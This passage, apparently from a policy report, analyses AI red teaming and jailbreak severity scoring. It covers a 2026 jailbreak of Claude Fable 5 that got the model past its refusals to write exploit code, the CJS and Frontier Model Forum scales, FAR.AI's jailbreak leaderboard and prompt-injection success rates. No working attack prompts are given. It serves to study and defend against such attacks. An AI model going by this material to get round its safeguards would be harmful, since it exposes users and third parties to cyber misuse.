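Companies can also pass findings to each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could spread a warning much faster than a standard would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how much members use the agreement, which would let outsiders judge its value without seeing the jailbreaks members share.

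Their larger proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by the same criteria, notify every affected company and publish totals. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released a first attempt, FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. Standards committees would gain most from the totals, because they could learn how common and severe each type of jailbreak is, and how long companies take to fix it, without handling dangerous prompts.

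### Whether companies write the rules around themselves

The companies that hold the findings also help write the texts. Google says it distilled SAIF from practices it had already developed and used. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, sponsors can have representatives on its governing board and technical steering committee. CoSAI lists co-chairs from Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic. A critic could fairly suspect that texts written this way will require what large companies already do, which would cost those companies little but be expensive for their smaller rivals. The texts might also leave out requirements that large companies find inconvenient, such as an independent red team whose findings could delay a release.

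The companies' best reply is that nobody else has the evidence. The Azure exercise required access to Microsoft's internal systems, and Google knows better than any committee which defences have worked in its products. A practice that a large company has kept using for years is also likely to be more realistic than one that a committee devises.

This reply is strong for attacks inside a company's own systems but much weaker for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which outsiders can study through the public product, as the 464 competitors did. Companies also control some of the evidence only because their non-disclosure agreements prevent researchers from sharing it. A company that holds evidence has good reason to give it to a committee, but this does little to justify letting the company run the committee.

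Wider membership would help. Anyone can contribute to CoSAI's work. Its steering committee publishes minutes and has added OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance. The banks that contribute to ATLAS are probably a better counterweight, because they buy AI systems and would bear much of the loss if one failed.

### Public exercises in the United States and Singapore

Governments can also gather findings themselves. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three public exercises organised by the non-profit Humane Intelligence. They argue that in-house teams may sort harms into the developer's categories and overlook harms that users would name.

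The first exercise, in September and October 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Working with NIST's pilot programme for assessing AI risks, they tried to make three language models fail in everyday roles: a meal planner that should not give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser that should get its facts right, and a film guide that should not reveal endings.

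The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at a security conference that October. Four owners of AI models submitted office software for testing. The testers attacked it and also assessed whether the risk categories in NIST's Generative AI Profile were useful for red teaming. Guidance writers rarely get such a direct check of their text from ordinary company testing.

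Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence on the third exercise, which tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The results helped identify gaps and provided data for new testing benchmarks, which the government is developing. Singapore also proposed the ISO/IEC specification on testing generative AI, so it is well placed to bring such findings to an international committee.

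Several of the people who wrote the paper helped run the exercises, so their enthusiasm is to be expected. The approach has a clear advantage over company reports because a public body can decide what to test and whom to invite. It is less suited to testing the most dangerous capabilities. Hundreds of strangers can be asked to make a film guide spoil an ending, but a government cannot safely ask them to extract instructions for a biological weapon. Evidence about safeguards against such requests will have to come from companies and vetted testers.

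## Why did one jailbreak lead to a common severity scale?

In June 2026, the US government acted on evidence of this kind. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and about a day after Amazon told officials, Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone. The companies and the government had no shared way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted a severity scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum released a similar one in November.

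### From Amazon's report to the export controls

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions with different limits. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red teaming on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, by its own staff, private testers and the US and UK governments. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks, since it suspected that no developer could prevent them all.

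Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its finding on Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called too. Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

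The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The government had never used such powers on an AI model, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

### How serious was the finding?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

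David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the government's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating a consumer product from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An unnamed source told Axios that the company had been "overly confident".

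Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

Many security specialists agreed. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". In the letter, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but denied that they are "uniquely good".

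Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told CyberScoop that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws, and that Fable 5 had at first refused. After several manual steps, they obtained scripts for testing whether a patch works. Moussouris considered writing such scripts the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. But a script that tests a patch has to attempt the attack, so the same code can help an intruder.

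Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the models are widely available, so anyone with the report could check the results. The results are strong evidence that the researchers had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

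Sacks also worried about what else the same jailbreak might let through, which comparing existing outputs can't show. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. Tom's Hardware cites a report in the news outlet Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

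Senator Mark Warner objected mainly to the process. He accepted that export limits on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but wanted Congress to create a predictable system for testing and approving the models.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

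The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could do the same work. The fix may therefore have added little security while making the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users. An agreed severity rating could have helped Anthropic and the government decide whether to make the change.

Anthropic wrote that developers and governments had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks developers should fix first and when governments should act. It announced that it would draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

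A standard that simply prohibited jailbreaks would not work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who co-wrote the agency's taxonomy of attacks, published the proof that June. If every model has jailbreaks, people need a way to tell which jailbreaks are dangerous.

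### What the classifiers should block

Anthropic's draft covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and it depends on a distinction between four kinds of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are dangerous but also part of a security professional's job.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders.
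- Benign uses include fixing known bugs and analysing logs.

Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two kinds. Red teaming is on this list as a high-risk dual use, so Anthropic expects the model to refuse to help with it until the company can better check who is asking.

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, so it is less serious than a universal jailbreak.

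Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in the margin. That fits the vulnerabilities, which other models could find. It fits the exploit less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The safeguard failed to block something it should have, even if this gave attackers nothing new.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

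- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as scanners, public exploit kits and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
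- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, can score 0.

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws in a program and only five are real. Picking out the five still takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

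The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines a level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a Critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a Low one. Anthropic reported no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. If it was using "critical" in this sense, there could still have been High ones.

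If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other qualities. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that worked every time could score points on three other axes even if it gave attackers no new capability.

The rule covers only the extreme case. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total, and starts at the same level, as one that scores 1 on all four. Yet the first gives experts a dangerous new ability, while the second slightly improves on existing tools.

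A scorer can correct this by raising the level, but may not lower it below the calculated one. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is severe enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing result and then explaining it away. A developer could still get a lower level by scoring the axes leniently, and scoring the capability gain as zero would be enough to do so.

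On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that took Fable 5 off the market would rate CJS-0, because other models could do the same work. The government might have disputed that score, but both sides could have tested it. The draft is less useful for Sacks's other worry. Scoring stops when the gain is zero, before breadth is considered, so a harmless first example could end the inquiry too early. Red teams would need to find the most dangerous thing a jailbreak unlocks before scoring it.

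### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that companies around the world had built into their products. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would rate as more severe because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, which makes the capability gain large. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would score 0 for breadth, which would keep the total low. But Anthropic also gives a new, critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies raising the severity level.

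If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak therefore rates CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, but the Forum intends it to work across developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3. The first two ratings in the table make up a jailbreak's severity, and the last two make up its likelihood.

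| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack task, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
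| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating that runs from low to critical.

These are nearly the same four questions as in Anthropic's draft, and Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar". Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the new text.

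The most important change is that the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should prevent the tie between a dangerous secret jailbreak and a trivial well-known one. To define the top of the capability gain axis, Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak could remove all of a weak model's safeguards and still leave it no better than public tools, so the jailbreak would seem to fit both ends of the Forum's axis. The Forum's emphasis on improvement over existing tools suggests that such a jailbreak should score zero.

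The Forum expects developers to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbreak that only helped someone do the same would add nothing. It could score higher if it made possible a better attack than the ones on sale.

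The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

### What CVSS got wrong

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic cited CVSS as a model. CVSS gave software makers, customers and governments a common language for describing severity, which Anthropic and the White House lacked in June.

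CVSS rates a flaw by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it allows. Its base score doesn't depend on what attackers could do by other means. Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, while a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell has dropped to zero on Anthropic's scale. These scores don't conflict, because Log4Shell still puts an unpatched server in great danger whether or not an AI model can find the flaw.

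Resilient Cyber warns mainly about how organisations used CVSS. Many, including the US federal government, set repair deadlines by its base score, although that score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no more than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers factors such as exploitation and exposure.

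Another system, EPSS, uses data from real attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams that follow it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work. The Forum's likelihood ratings are judgements about a technique and don't use records of attacks. Developers could supply such records. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it could publish how often it sees each one in use.

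A jailbreak's consequences also depend on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that controls a company's live systems. The same technique would get the same score for both, though the agent could do far more damage. CVSS has optional scores for local circumstances, but most organisations never calculated them, and Resilient Cyber expects the same to happen with jailbreaks.

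### The moving baseline

Scoring jailbreaks against the tools available at the time is dangerous because scores can fall even as attackers gain more options. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model lets attackers find a kind of flaw that no other tool can find, and it earns a high score. Over the next year, three rivals release models that find such flaws without a jailbreak. The jailbreak's score falls to zero, and each rival can defend its own release by pointing to the others, although attackers now have four models to choose from.

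*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about safety policies in general, warning that developers who measure risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

With a fixed baseline, developers would spend time blocking work that anyone could do with a free tool, and they would hinder defenders, as Anthropic's June repair did. The Frontier Model Forum also observes that an advanced cyber capability can become ordinary defensive practice. For example, scanners that detect Log4Shell let companies find and patch it.

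A baseline can therefore move because defenders have caught up, as with Log4Shell, or because attackers have gained more suppliers. A lower score is right in the first case. In the second, one more jailbreak may add little harm, but the total danger has grown. Neither scale separates the two cases, and Anthropic's example is of the first, more reassuring kind.

Scorers could reduce the problem by publishing the date of every capability-gain score and the list of tools used for comparison. Readers would then know whether a zero meant that every scanner finds the same thing or that two other chatbots will also do it. Scorers could also report a measure that does not depend on what other tools can do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably.

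### Other kinds of harm

Neither scale covers chemical or biological weapons, although Fable 5 also has safeguards against those. Some earlier scoring systems are broader. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes one from the security company 0DIN that covers illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. For each type of harm, the system scores how much prohibited content a model produces on a scale from 0 to 100, then combines these scores into an overall score from 0 to 10.

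Developers would struggle to extend the newer scales to biology. To measure capability gain in cybersecurity, testers can give several models the same code and check which of the flaws they find are real, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can safely make a pathogen to test whether a model's instructions work. Defenders also benefit greatly when models find software flaws, whereas working instructions for a biological weapon have almost no defensive use. Starting with cybersecurity is reasonable, provided that nobody treats a low cyber score as a rating of the whole jailbreak, because a technique that gives hackers nothing new might still get a model to provide dangerous biological information.

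Prompt injection also falls outside both scales. An injection that makes the email assistant forward the manager's contract to a thief causes harm without teaching the thief anything new about hacking. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers data poisoning and agent misbehaviour as well as jailbreaks.

### Who does the scoring

A developer that scores a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to score it low. Anthropic was one side of the June dispute, supplied the evidence that the finding was minor, and then wrote a scale that, given that evidence, rates the finding zero. This doesn't make the scale wrong, and Moussouris and the signatories of Stamos's letter had also judged the finding minor before the scale existed. But a government that distrusts a developer has little reason to accept the developer's score.

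Rivals are not neutral either. Amazon reported the jailbreak and is helping to write the standard, but it also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. A competitor might give a finding a high severity score out of self-interest.

Resilient Cyber suggests moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI or, preferably, OWASP's scoring project. Its writer is a founding member of that project and admits to bias. The project's other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, JP Morgan and several AI developers, so it has more independent members than the Forum. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed is another candidate.

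Whoever maintains the scale, the Forum could test it before finalizing it. It could ask the developers of the affected models, a rival, a government laboratory and an outside specialist to score the same 20 jailbreaks separately. If the developers' scores were consistently lower than everyone else's, the Forum would have good reason to give the job to someone else. If the scores varied without a pattern, the definitions would need more work first.

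## How much does a red-team result prove?

A severity scale can rate only the jailbreaks that someone has found. If a red team gets the email assistant to forward the manager's contract, that one success proves the assistant has a weakness. If the team fails, it has shown only that these testers found no way in with the time, budget and access they had. The assistant may be secure, or the company may have hired testers who were wrong for the job.

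A red-team result depends heavily on who does the testing, and also on how much time they have. In the competitions covered by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers broke a model at least once. A company that had relied on one of the other 3,329 might have concluded that its model was safe. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Skilled teams with enough time have usually managed to break the models they tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the time of GPT-5, Davies reports that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although the work had become much harder.

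### No success in 1,000 attempts

Even when a red team finds no working attacks, it can estimate an upper limit on the share that would work. Suppose it draws 1,000 attacks at random from a large pool and all of them fail. If 0.3% of the pool worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool work. To approximate this limit when every attempt fails, statisticians divide three by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three.

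The limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way. It doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, or an attacker who knows which attacks to pick from it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran a search of this kind in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from jailbreaks that were already public. The blocks combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

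Timm and colleagues tested all 1,500 attacks on each of four models. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

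| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A random test is a poor measure of how often a skilled attacker would succeed. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. However, the domains where random search succeeded most were also the ones where the expert did best, so a company could use cheap automated attacks to decide which domains its specialists should test.

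For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives the limit of 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the toolkit could contain that many universal jailbreaks for either model even though the search found none. Timm and colleagues also left out dynamic attacks, in which the attacker adapts the prompt to the model's answers. They expect these to be especially effective against the most robust models, but running them at this scale would have cost too much. The test therefore didn't include the attacks most likely to beat the two models that did best.

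The $14,200 needs the same caution. FAR.AI calculated average cost by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. When it found none, it used the rule of three to set a floor, as though about three of the 1,000 attacks might have worked. The same $14,200 floor applies to biological requests on all four models, including Grok 4.5, because random search found no universal jailbreak there either. The floor depends on how much FAR.AI searched, so a larger search that also found nothing would have raised it without any change to the models.

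Even where the search succeeded, the estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24. An appendix to the technical report puts it at $206 for an attacker who screens each attack on a few requests and stops at the first confirmed jailbreak, and at $954 for one who skips the screening. The models rank in the same order under every method, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices. All the prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

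A successful attack in this test proves that the safeguards failed, but not that anyone could use the reply to do harm. The team checked whether replies were specific, relevant and usable in form, but not whether the instructions were correct.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, a developer should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

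The Minimal Standard accounts for the fact that failing a red-team test proves more than passing one. A model that fails has a weakness that its developer could fix using only publicly described defences that other developers already use. A model that passes may still be insecure, and FAR.AI warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety".

Unlike the ETSI standard or NIST's guidance, FAR.AI's text comes close to setting a pass mark. Although it is called a standard, no standards body has voted on it, so for now it is one organisation's proposal. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, but they would first need to decide what "reliably" means. If they used the leaderboard's 75% threshold, a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests about chemical weapons would not count against a model, even though that success rate would be enough for most attackers.

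### One attempt, 15 or 100

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That comes to 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. An email assistant that resists 99% of hostile emails is therefore poorly protected against someone who sends 100 of them.

In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong prompt injections got past Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% success rate would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

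The likely reason is that an average combines easy targets with hard ones. Two email assistants could each have 100 tasks that an attacker might hijack, and the attacker's average success rate could be 1% per attempt on both. If every task in the first assistant has a 1% chance of being hijacked on each attempt, the attacker will have hijacked about 63 of them after 100 attempts at each. If the second assistant fails every time on one task and never on the rest, the attacker will still have hijacked only one. The one-attempt rate is the same for both assistants, so testers who want to know what a persistent attacker could achieve have to make repeated attempts.

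Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that gives the attacker 15 attempts. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

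Gray Swan (2026) has since made many such results public through a tracker, launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks covering prompt injection, misuse and agent behaviour. It has published reports on 78 models. For chemical and biological safeguards, the main measure is the chance that a single attempt breaks them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical requests and 2.9% on biological ones, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would raise Astra's chemical rate from 1.4% to 19%. The real figure is probably lower, for the reason above, but it can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate alone.

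These numbers are compatible with FAR.AI's counts of zero universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan reports that 3.3% of attempts at biological requests succeeded against the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. An attack can get an answer to one request without working on three-quarters of them, as a universal jailbreak must. Someone who needs help with a long project would want a universal jailbreak, but one lucky attempt could be enough for someone with a single question.

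Gray Swan sells testing and protection to the developers it ranks. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over what it publishes. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which also makes models. NVIDIA evidently gets no favorable treatment in Gray Swan's competitions, because its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in the November round. Attacks on it succeeded in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break.

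### Why success rates often can't be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three published rates for prompt injection. One is the 20.0% within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports two others from OpenAI's own tests: about 0.05% for direct attacks written by an automated attacker, and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. All three can be correct, but a buyer who compared 0.05% for Sol with 2.0% for Opus 5 would wrongly conclude that Sol is more resistant.

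Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain that two success rates can be compared only if they describe the same thing and the researchers measure it accurately. In their example of a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three. Because the survival periods differ, nobody can conclude from these figures that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Red-team results often fail to meet one of the two conditions.

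The most common problem is the number of attempts behind a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The comparison used the best of 392 replies to each request for the first method, but only one reply for the second. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, and got at least one successful reply to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had a reported success rate of 88%, so much of that rate may have come from repetition. Success rates can also differ within a single exercise, as they did in the agent red-teaming competition, depending on whether they are calculated per attempt or per submission.

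The goals can also differ. Those 160 requests came from a study that presented them as violations of AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A model that answered the two harmless requests would still have looked unsafe.

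The judge's errors can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose two assistants each face 100 attacks, 50 attacks succeed against each, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For the first assistant, the judge counts 38 of the 50 successes and mistakenly adds eight failed attacks, for a total of 46. For the second, it counts 45 successes and mistakenly adds 15 failed attacks, for a total of 60. The second assistant appears much less secure, although the two are equally secure. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors for each system as well as for each method of attack.

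FAR.AI partly meets this demand. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 replies. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Its miss rates on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were nearly the same, so it is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between those two models. The replies from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no real successes, so the judge's miss rate for them can't be calculated.

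The misses also make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% on average. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes in a small sample. At that rate, a perfect attack would score about 67%, below the threshold. This could help explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's biological attacks reached 75% against the older Grok 4.3. The judge may well miss fewer successes when an attack is strong and the replies are explicit. Either way, FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

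Finally, the system under test changes. In tests with the same ten attacks, none of the expert's biological attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, but the new version did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. The result also depends on the form of the test. Cisco (2026) attacked models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Lite, they differed by 35 points in the opposite direction, so a buyer could not adjust single-message results by a fixed amount to estimate the results of longer conversations.

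Companies do little to make comparison easier. In mid-2026, VentureBeat set out what four developers had published about prompt injection:

| Developer | Kinds of use tested | Repeated attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Yes, up to 200 |
| OpenAI | Connections to other services | No |
| Google | None published | No |
| Meta | Tasks from a public benchmark for agents | No |

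Developers that test more kinds of use, with more attempts, will usually publish worse-looking numbers, so a buyer who looked only for the lowest percentage would penalise them for testing more thoroughly. The same weakness affects tests well beyond prompt injection. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for better measures of probability and a clearer link between each score and the real-world risk.

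### "Security theater" and the replies to it

If the numbers change this easily, a company can choose the exercise that makes it look best. Feffer and colleagues raise a similar concern, which they call "security theater". They examined six early exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Public reports gave specific examples of the behaviour in only three cases, and none gave the full cost of the exercise. Developers often didn't say how they had fixed the problems, so readers couldn't tell whether the fixes were sufficient. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company mentions the exercise to reassure people but leaves out what it found.

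Red teams may also fail to test for the right harms. When testers had little time, some kept testing for a kind of harm that was easy to produce and didn't try harder ones. An in-house team may never recommend blocking a release because its employer wants to launch, and an outside team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to enforce that advice.

Six exercises from the first years of AI red teaming are weak evidence of what companies do now. Releasing a model after finding faults does not by itself show that a company acted badly, because the exercise is meant to find faults so they can be repaired. The complaint that evidence of repairs is missing is harder to answer.

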